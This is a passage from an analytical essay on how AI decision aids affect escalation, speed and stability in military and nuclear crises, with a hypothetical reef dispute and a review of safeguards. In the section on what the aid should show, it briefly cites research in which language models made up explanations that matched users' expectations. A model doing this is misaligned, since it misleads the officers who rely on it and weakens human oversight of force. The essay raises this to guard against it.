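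Fear can also compound when neither side knows how nervous the other is. Suppose Osk thinks there is a 15% chance that Verrin's government will attack whatever happens. Otherwise, Verrin will attack only if it puts the risk of an attack by Osk above some limit. Osk thinks there is a 30% chance that this limit is 10%, a 20% chance that it is 40%, and a 35% chance that it is 60%. Verrin believes the same about Osk. The initial 15% is enough to make the most nervous kind of government attack, which brings the total risk to 45%. That exceeds the 40% limit, so the total rises to 65%, which exceeds the 60% limit and brings the total to 100%. If better warning raised only the calmest kind of government's limit, from 60% to 75%, the total would stop at 65%, and that kind of government could still wait.

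### Time to check

A decision aid that speeds up analysis gives people more time to think, but they can lose that time if an opponent becomes able to attack sooner. Suppose Verrin's missiles would hit Osk's harbour 20 minutes after the first sign of an attack, and Osk's staff need 12 minutes to work out what they are seeing. Ministers then have 8 minutes to decide. An aid that cuts the analysis to 2 minutes gives them 18. But if software shortens Verrin's preparations so that the missiles arrive after 10 minutes, Osk's ministers are back to 8. They also now depend on the aid's analysis, because staff don't have time to repeat it by hand.

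*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) also argues in a footnote that using automation to react faster may give a side more time if only that side does it, but may do harm if both do. It links this to what Schelling called the "premium on haste".

Extra minutes help a great deal if they bring new evidence. In the most dangerous case in the table, *F* is 40, *S* is 100 and Osk's estimate is 0.5. Suppose a radar check would show whether an attack is really under way. Striking at once loses 40. If Osk waits for the check, there is a 0.5 chance that there is no attack and it loses nothing. If there is an attack, Osk loses 40 if it can still strike first and 100 if Verrin's missiles land before the check is finished. If *r* is the chance that a real attack lands before the check is finished, the expected loss from waiting is 20 + 30*r*, which is less than 40 as long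 as *r* is below two-thirds.

Faster analysis by Osk lowers *r*, and a faster attack by Verrin raises it. But if Osk's ministers spend the extra minutes rereading the original warning, their estimate stays at 0.5, and under the model they should still strike.

Some current work aims to provide this kind of check. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or detect a faulty sensor. Comparing signatures might have helped Petrov recognise that the apparent launches were sunlight on clouds. Agahi cautions that detecting a launch is easier than judging whether it is a threat, which depends on political context the software may lack.

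*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes how speed could make a crisis more or less stable. Faster detection could give leaders time to think more slowly and carefully. But a government that fears losing a conventional war within hours may decide to launch its nuclear weapons on warning, before the enemy's arrive, or let field commanders launch without asking. Horowitz also notes, as a reason for doubt, that nuclear war plans already allow for things going badly and quickly. There is too little evidence to settle the matter, because militaries have only begun to bring modern AI into nuclear systems.

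Horowitz expects the danger to change as people get used to the technology. At first they may trust it too much and accept a false warning. After some embarrassing failures, they may trust it too little and ignore an improved system that could have exposed a false warning in time, so its speed would not help them.

A fast plan is also dangerous if leaders can't pause it. Isegoria quotes Schelling's account of the railways before the First World War, which could bring an army to the border in a few days but would fall into confusion if slowed. Full mobilisation might have been a prudent precaution for Russia against a German attack, but it would also threaten Germany. In July 1914 Tsar Nicholas II tried to order a partial mobilisation instead, but his generals objected that it would wreck the plan for a full one. Planning software might have helped by working out a partial mobilisation overnight.

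### Weapons that survive an attack

In a nuclear crisis, speed may matter less than second-strike capability, a country's ability to retaliate after an attack. If retaliation is nearly certain, striking first is almost as disastrous as being struck. If the loss from striking first (*F*) is 95 and the loss from being struck first (*S*) is 100, even believing that an attack is 90% likely would not justify striking first. Horowitz argues that countries confident they could retaliate have less reason to take risks with AI. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be more tempted to automate because they have more reason to fear losing their weapons.

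AI could weaken that confidence by helping an attacker find mobile missile launchers and submarines. Horowitz and colleagues think many people overstate this danger. An attacker has to deliver a weapon before the launcher moves, and small underwater drones have short-range sensors and poor communications. The attacker would also have to destroy every submarine at nearly the same time, since a single surviving weapon could destroy a city. But a government that wrongly believes its missiles are exposed may still raise its alert level or delegate authority to launch. In the model, Osk acts on what it believes *F* and *S* to be, and software salesmen on both sides have reasons to exaggerate both.

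The Soviet Union's Perimeter system shows how automation might relieve the pressure to act quickly but create another danger. In most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and send them the order to fire. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. A leader who trusted such a system would not need to launch on the first warning, because retaliation would follow even if the leader died. But if the system wrongly detected both an attack and a loss of contact with the General Staff, it could start a nuclear war.

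Governments may also find this kind of automation attractive because it could make their nuclear threats more credible. Payne cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz in which automated systems could have this effect because they left people less control.

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, doubts that AI will make either side's forces fully visible. In his 2023 book, *Deterrence under uncertainty*, he argues that AI could change deterrence enormously even if retaliatory forces stay safe. According to a review of the book by Karadeniz (2025), Geist expects opponents to keep hiding by moving around and exploiting ambiguity, however good the sensors get. Geist also describes "fog-of-war machines", AI systems that would deceive an opponent's sensors and analysts.

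Such machines could make a crisis more or less stable. If Verrin can't tell Osk's ships from decoys, it can't count on destroying them, so its *F* rises. But false signals also make it harder to judge whether an attack is coming, so *p* becomes less reliable. The stabilising effect depends on Verrin knowing that it may be deceived. If its aid labels the decoys as real ships with high confidence, Verrin will expect a first strike to work and discover the mistake only after attacking.

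### RAND's game of thinking machines

The best-known attempt to observe decisions made at machine speed is a wargame from 2020. The researchers wanted to know whether such decisions would lead to equally fast escalation. Yuna Wong, who led the study, describes it in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). The game was set in a future Asia where China was the dominant power and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four countries had AI and autonomous systems.

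In RAND's wargame, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, according to RAND. Players also changed how much freedom their machines had in order to signal resolve. This is worrying because a machine with more freedom is harder to hold back if the signal fails. RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at interpreting such signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

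The researchers had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring much. Wong said the first human deaths "really raised the temperature" and that it was a different game afterwards. This fits Lin-Greenberg's finding that people retaliate less for a lost drone, but it also suggests that this restraint can end quickly once people die.

RAND called the work exploratory, and its findings on speed come from a single game. The game had no slower version for comparison, so it can't show how much of the escalation was due to speed rather than to the scenario. The machines were imaginary, so people had to decide how they would behave. Many could act on their own, whereas an officer has to approve what Osk's aid recommends. The result applies to decision aids mainly when officers approve recommendations too quickly to read them.

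CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes more controlled crisis games, run in early 2023 as a randomised trial. Players with at least ten years of national security experience received different amounts of information about how far a rival had adopted AI. A similar trial that varied the time allowed for each decision could separate the effect of speed from that of the scenario.

The political scientist James Johnson expects AI to be destabilising. In *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, Johnson (2021) revisits Posen's Cold War ideas and asks whether AI makes inadvertent escalation more likely. In an article for War on the Rocks, he argues that speed, shortened decisions and disinformation make a crisis depend more on chance. In the model, these mostly distort *p*. With a limit of 0.6 and an honest estimate of 0.2, Osk would be safe until a run of false reports pushed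 the estimate to 0.7.

Johnson had argued earlier that decision aids would be "fundamentally destabilizing" because they would replace human critical thinking, empathy and intuition. An aid that sent Petrov a radar reading five minutes sooner would have given him more evidence to weigh, whereas one that sent its own conclusion to his superiors would have bypassed his judgment. Johnson's argument is stronger against the second kind of aid, but it is theoretical and does not show how often aids would be used that way.

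### Forecasting the opponent's reply

In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Robert Peters (2026) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argues that the Pentagon should use AI in nuclear planning to understand escalation pathways, meaning the ways an opponent might respond to each American move. Peters rejects giving software any authority to launch or to choose targets.

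Peters gives an invented example in which the United States destroys a Chinese naval base on Hainan with conventional weapons. The model estimates a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance that China does nothing, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on the base in Guam, and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. A commander would treat these figures as one input among several.

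That is the kind of conditional forecast Osk needs, and an explicit 12% chance of nuclear war could stop a planner who had thought only about the base. But no nuclear-armed country has ever destroyed another's naval base, so nobody could check whether the right figure was 12%, 3% or 30%. The probabilities of the four outcomes also add up to 100%, so the forecast excludes a cyberattack, a blockade or an offer to talk. Peters writes that if AI can predict such reactions better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it, but nobody knows how to test whether it can for events this rare.

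Comparisons between options may be more trustworthy than the percentages. If a strike on Hainan looks riskier than a strike on ships at sea under every reasonable assumption about Chinese leaders, planners learn something useful even if they don't believe the 12%. They could make these comparisons months before a crisis, using the software's speed to try hundreds of assumptions. In the middle of a crisis, that speed might only mean that a general with five minutes to decide gets one set of numbers.

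Peters quotes the retired general Jack Shanahan, who warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that the risks of greatly speeding up nuclear decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

### Two aids and one telephone

When both sides have decision aids, military moves speed up much more than diplomacy does. Suppose it takes six hours to arrange a call between the prime ministers of Osk and Verrin, because staff have to brief them and find interpreters. If each navy takes a day to answer the other's move, the call happens before the next move. If decision aids cut the time between moves to 20 minutes, the navies can make 18 moves before the call.

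A difference in speed between the two sides can also make a crisis less stable. Osk's aid may recommend a radio warning with a 20-minute deadline for an answer. If Verrin still makes decisions through a committee that meets at noon, the aid may record each silence as a refusal and recommend a stronger warning. Verrin's committee would then find three warnings, each stronger than the last, and might take them together as an ultimatum.

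A sensible defensive move can set off an attack. Suppose Verrin puts the chance of an attack by Osk at 30%. Osk's aid recommends sending the fleet out of harbour, where it would be harder to destroy. Verrin's aid rates this move as three times as likely if Osk is about to attack as if it isn't, which raises the estimate to 56%. Verrin's threshold for striking first used to be 60%, so it would have waited. But Osk's faster attack planning has lowered that threshold to 50%, so Verrin strikes. Officers on both sides may have approved every step, and each step was reasonable given what they could see.

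If Osk had moved its fleet a month earlier, the move would probably have alarmed Verrin less, and Osk would have had time to explain it. The loop described earlier, in which decision aids probe each other, is also easier to break when days pass between rounds. Deadlines may also change the advice itself, as they seemed to do with GPT-5.2 in Payne's games.

### When a slow dispute becomes a fast crisis

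Very little of this applies to the reef in its first year. If Osk would lose 60 in the war that followed a first strike, and loses 1 by letting another mile go, then *F*/*S* is 60. A probability can't exceed 1, so fear of the next buoy could never justify firing first. Osk has weeks to think about each step, and the main danger is that it will do nothing in that time. An aid that answers in seconds helps Osk catch a boat before it leaves, but makes little difference to a decision the cabinet has been putting off since January.

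The reasoning begins to apply when one side could quickly lose something large by waiting. If Verrin brings missile boats within range of the harbour where Osk keeps its fleet, *S* may jump from 1 to 100. Deaths can have a similar effect by raising what each government thinks is at stake. So can the arrival of an ally. CNAS's *Slaughter in the East China Sea* describes a wargame set in 2030, in which Chinese troops seize a Japanese island and American forces come to support Japan with orders to try to avoid combat with China. The game suggested that American forces could not step in without exchanging fire with Chinese forces.

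The crisis that led to the Six-Day War began on 13 May 1967, when Soviet officials wrongly told Egypt that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. Egypt sent its army into the Sinai desert. An Egyptian general went to Syria to check and found no build-up, but the army stayed in the Sinai. On 22 May President Nasser announced that he was closing the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, a coercive step well short of an attack. By then Israel was calling up its reserves, which took much of its workforce away from their jobs, so waiting hurt its economy. On the morning of 5 June the Israeli air force destroyed most of Egypt's aircraft on the ground. Historians still argue about whether Egypt would have attacked.

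Pre-emptive wars are rare. Horowitz and colleagues cite an article by the political scientist Dan Reiter, who found only three since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and the war of 1967. Governments usually have good reasons to let the other side fire first, including the blame and loss of allies that come with starting a war. These belong in *F*, so an aid that counts only ships and missiles will set the limit too low.

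*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) lists shorter decision timelines among five factors that could make smaller conflicts more dangerous, and recommends studying these factors first. For Osk, that would mean watching for the moment when the dispute speeds up. Counting incursions at the reef might not reveal that moment, because Verrin might move its missile boats towards the harbour in the same week it sends fewer boats to the reef.

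## Which safeguards could keep thresholds where governments set them?

The best-supported safeguards are independent confirmation before anyone uses force and agreements between navies on dangerous manoeuvres. Both mainly prevent over-response. Safeguards against under-response, such as a baseline that nobody can quietly update, are well reasoned but have had very little testing. This is a problem for Osk because Verrin has been taking the reef in steps too small to provoke force.

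### Why a human approver is not enough

The usual safeguard is a rule that a person must approve any use of force. In the United States, Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on lethal autonomy, covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons. As Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*, the directive doesn't cover software that analyses intelligence or ranks courses of action. They argue that such software has escaped scrutiny because people wrongly presume that the human role is safe.

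The strike on the school in Minab shows how people can miss an error. A fence had separated the school from the neighbouring Iranian base since some time between 2013 and 2016. According to Defense One (2026), the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed this, and Central Command apparently failed to check the agency's data against another agency's because targeting was moving too fast. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* calls AI's part in the strike unclear, so people may have passed on the old mistake without any help from software.

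Speed makes human review harder. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. One officer approving every target would have had about 86 seconds for each. Real staffs share the work and choose many targets in advance, but former officials told O'Connor that people may be unable to keep up with the AI systems. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a similar warning from critics at a hearing in Washington.

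At the reef, an approver would have plenty of time but often nothing to approve, because officials wouldn't ask a minister for permission to ignore a buoy. The power to stop bad proposals doesn't help much when nobody proposes a response.

### What the aid should show

*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) advises commanders to ask what an aid is meant to do, whether its data supports its conclusions, and how its users will understand those conclusions.

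Tracing each claim to its source helps with the second question. If every claim links to a dated document with a named author, an officer can see that three reports about building materials came from one dock worker. The link should also show whether a machine wrote the text. Schuler notes that the Pentagon's principles already require traceable AI. Yet a chatbot's mistake about a Chinese ship's cargo circulated as an ordinary report. Software that blocks any report with a missing link would be harder to ignore than the principles.

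The aid's own explanation is a poor substitute for the source data. Probasco and colleagues cite research in which language models made up reasons that matched users' expectations, and other research in which such explanations made people more willing to accept wrong advice. An officer who asks the aid why it labeled a boat hostile may be worse informed than one who opens the radar track.

The crew of *Vincennes* settled on one explanation too early. A display of rival explanations and their odds might make that mistake less likely, though the wording matters. Probasco and colleagues compare a display that gives "a 90% chance of an uprising" with one showing that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators. They prefer the second because it describes a record without implying knowledge of the future. They report no experiment on whether commanders make better decisions with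 it.

Osk's display should also show the number of cases. Nine out of ten and 900 out of 1,000 are both 90%, but with ten cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%. With 1,000 it is probably between 88% and 92%. There may be no past cases for a buoy inside a reef, and if so the display should show that.

A fixed historical baseline shown beside the recent one is probably the most useful feature against salami slicing. An official who sees only the recent baseline could conclude that the pressure is nearly over, as with the Chinese flights near Taiwan. Osk should also decide who may change the fixed baseline. If a change requires a minister's signature, accepting 13 boats a week as normal becomes a dated political decision.

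The aid should keep its estimate of intent separate from its recommendation. Suppose it puts the chance of a campaign at 40%. With the whole reef at stake, Osk should resist only if that chance is above about 43%, so the aid recommends holding back. A minister who sees only the recommendation won't know that an increase of about three percentage points would have reversed it. Separation may also keep a language model from adjusting its estimate to suit a plan it has already written, but the evidence for this is indirect.

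Finally, engineers need to test the aid on ambiguous cases, because success on easy ones may not carry over. Probasco and colleagues note that software trained to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston may do badly in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. An aid tested on tanks and missile launchers may likewise do badly at the reef. Probasco and colleagues also cite research showing that few tactical or operational models, apart from those based on physics, have been adequately validated.

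Osk's test cases should include real encroachments, innocent approaches and unresolved incidents. The right answer for the unresolved incidents is that the evidence is inconclusive. Engineers should ask each question several times and in different words. They would have to repeat these tests whenever a supplier replaces the underlying model.

### What the organisation should require

Independent confirmation requires an officer to have evidence from outside the aid before using force, which prevents over-response based on a false premise. In 1983 Petrov could draw on optical images that showed no missiles, and in 2026 officials stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship after looking at the original intelligence. However, two successful cases don't show how often the safeguard works, and nobody counts the justified operations that a second check wrongly stopped.

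IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, want something stricter, namely standards ensuring that no intelligence report goes out with AI-generated errors. No standard can guarantee that. A confirmation rule is more realistic because it can still work after a false report has got through.

How much confirmation Osk needs should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. A duty officer might radio a ship based on the aid's output alone, but need a photograph before boarding it and a second, separate source before firing. A crew under attack would be exempt from these requirements. Probasco and colleagues similarly recommend that commanders set criteria for using an aid and tighten them as conditions change, much as they already do with rules of engagement.

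Probes need political approval because ministers can know about operations that a ship's crew does not, such as the commando raids near the *Maddox*. But approval alone is not enough, since officials in Washington knew about those raids and still sent the ship back. Each request for approval should list everything else Osk is doing nearby and describe how a nervous Verrin with no hostile intent would see the probe.

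The United States has moved in the other direction on lethal force. Citing current and former national security personnel, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration lowered the level of authorisation required to use it.

A periodic review of small steps is the organisational counterpart of the fixed baseline. Every three months, Osk's cabinet could compare a map of the reef from a fixed date with today's, read a list of every step it had let pass, and ask whether it would have accepted them all if they had happened in one night. The cabinet would then have to weigh the whole reef, and it should resist on much weaker evidence when the whole reef is at stake than when a single mile is. Ministers should have to record whether they accept the changes, will try to reverse them, or are drawing a new line. The case for this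 is mostly logical, because there is no good record of which governments have held such reviews.

Staff also need to rehearse without the aid, to keep their own skills and in case it fails or an opponent deceives it. Some evidence from medicine suggests that skills fade after people start using AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found a growth fell from 28% before its introduction to 22% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall. Osk could have one watch a month work from radar screens and paper logs, then compare its conclusions with the aid's.

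Probasco and colleagues also want operators to qualify on an aid, units to renew their certification regularly, and each unit to have an AI safety officer who records errors the way other safety officers record accidents. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making*, a later report from Georgetown University, proposes the same post but calls it a "responsible AI officer". CSET's *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* adds that senior decision-makers should take part in testing the systems they will rely on. A minister who has seen an aid mislabel a fishing boat in a test may ask better questions when it identifies another vessel.

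### What the American military changed in 2026

After the Minab strike, Central Command worked with Palantir and the Pentagon office in charge of Maven to revise the software in dozens of places. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes software that can reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Central Command added more open-source intelligence and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

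Adding open-source intelligence may be the most valuable of these changes, because that intelligence doesn't depend on the database that was wrong. If Maven used only that database again, it could confirm the same mistake. Maven still can't correct the military's authoritative databases by itself. By late September the Pentagon had not published its investigation, so outsiders couldn't check whether the changes addressed what caused the mistake.

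These reforms deal with outdated information about buildings. They would not have prevented the error about the Chinese ship, because that false claim was new and came from a chatbot. The military has announced no reform for that kind of mistake. The three senators asked inspectors general to examine both incidents and to look for others the public hasn't heard about. They also criticised the administration for revoking National Security Memorandum 25, a Biden-era directive on AI in national security.

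Meanwhile, the Pentagon has lost some of its capacity to check. In 2025 it ended a programme that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, Allam reports. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that it also cut civilian-protection staff, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. Maven may now flag more inconsistencies, but people still have to investigate them.

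### Rules that rivals share

Osk cannot make Verrin's captains steer more carefully through anything it does in its own headquarters. The United States and the Soviet Union had this problem in the 1960s, when their warships and aircraft regularly harassed each other. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan.

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It requires captains to stay out of the other side's formations and signal their manoeuvres, and it bans simulated attacks, such as aiming guns at a passing ship. It sets no minimum distance between ships. Naval officers from both sides meet each year to review recent incidents, mostly out of public view.

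Few safeguards have a measured record as good as this one. American officials counted more than 100 serious incidents a year in the late 1960s and about 40 potentially dangerous ones in the year to June 1983. The two counts may use different definitions. Relations had also improved by 1972, but they were terrible again by 1983, so better relations alone can't easily explain the lower number.

The agreement helped less when one side was deliberately enforcing a line. In February 1988, Soviet ships bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed and the United States insisted it had a right to cross. Verrin could likewise take the reef while obeying every rule of safe seamanship. The agreement renews automatically every three years, and neither Washington nor Moscow is known to have withdrawn.

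The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which 21 Pacific navies adopted in China in 2014, has similar rules but is voluntary. It doesn't cover the coast guards and fishing militias that carry out most of the coercion in the South China Sea. There is no comparable count of incidents for it.

Encounters between American and Chinese military aircraft suggest that written rules need political backing. The two governments agreed on rules for them in 2015, but the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. American officials reported a sharp drop after the two presidents met that November and agreed to resume military talks. The rules hadn't changed, so Beijing had probably told its pilots to behave differently.

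Hotlines help when one side might mistake the other's deliberate act for something worse. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963, after messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. In June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to help the ship and not to join the war. But a hotline only works if the other side answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In November 2025 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said the American and Chinese militaries had agreed to set up new channels.

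Agreements about AI itself are newer and weaker. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on military AI that calls for testing, training people to avoid automation bias, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration isn't legally binding, and although 58 countries had endorsed it by the end of 2024, China and Russia had not. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a further declaration on military AI, but the United States and China did not.

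In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement usefully rules out handing the launch decision to a machine, but it has no means of verification and doesn't address what information software may give the human. A president who launched because of a false warning would still be in control as the statement defines it.

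Formal limits look unlikely for now. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. They also explain that limits on AI are hard to verify. Under an earlier treaty, inspectors could measure neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical, but no such measurement exists for a decision aid. Fujimoto and Benz point instead to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation.

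Behaviour that both sides can see is therefore easier to agree on. In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents with autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, but the major powers have not signed one. It might help in cases like that of December 2016, when a Chinese warship took an American underwater drone from the sea off the Philippines while the ship operating it was nearby. China returned the drone five days later, after a diplomatic protest. Osk and Verrin could agree on markings for drones, a minimum distance from crewed ships, a ban on pointing targeting radar, and a procedure for returning lost machines. Either navy could check all of these with a camera or a radar receiver.

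Probasco and colleagues suggest that routine reporting of AI failures could make it easier for rivals to explain a malfunction that looks aggressive. Osk's claim that a drone strayed by accident would be more believable if Osk had admitted similar faults before. CSET also recommends restraint in attacks on other countries' AI systems. If Osk tampered with Verrin's warning software, it might cause the false alarm it fears.

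### What the safeguards cost

Confirmation takes time, and the delay can cause harm. After the *Eagle S* broke the first cable near Finland, any time spent checking would have brought the ship closer to the next four. Probasco and colleagues mention a rule associated with the American general Colin Powell, that commanders should decide with between 40% and 70% of the information, because if they wait for more, they often decide too late.

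Suppose a second check cuts Osk's mistaken use of force from 10% of innocent approaches to 2%, but lets 15% of real campaigns succeed while Osk waits. As before, using force against an innocent boat is a loss of 9 and letting a campaign pass is a loss of 12. If *h* is the share of approaches that belong to a campaign, the check reduces the expected loss per approach by 0.72 × (1 − *h*) and adds 1.8 × *h*. It is worthwhile if *h* is below about 29%. The check is probably worthwhile in an ordinary year at the reef, but it would not be in open war.

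Osk can improve this by sending a cutter alongside the boat while it waits. If that reduces the share of campaigns that succeed during the check from 15% to 5%, the check is worthwhile up to about 55%. The cutter does little harm if the boat turns out to be innocent, so the duty officer could send one without asking anybody.

Openness also has drawbacks. Annual meetings about incidents may reveal what Osk's sensors can see, and a published alarm level shows Verrin how far it can go without triggering an alarm, though random inspections limit the damage.

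Verrin may also refuse to adopt any of these restraints. Source tracing, fixed baselines and reviews of small steps would still help Osk. Limits on probing would put Osk at a disadvantage, because it would learn less about Verrin than Verrin learns about Osk. A confirmation rule is the easiest to exploit. If Verrin learned that Osk needs 20 minutes to confirm a threat, it could try to place its next buoy in 15. Osk's cabinet would therefore need to agree in advance on standing orders to remove unattended buoys, so that Verrin gains nothing by acting quickly.
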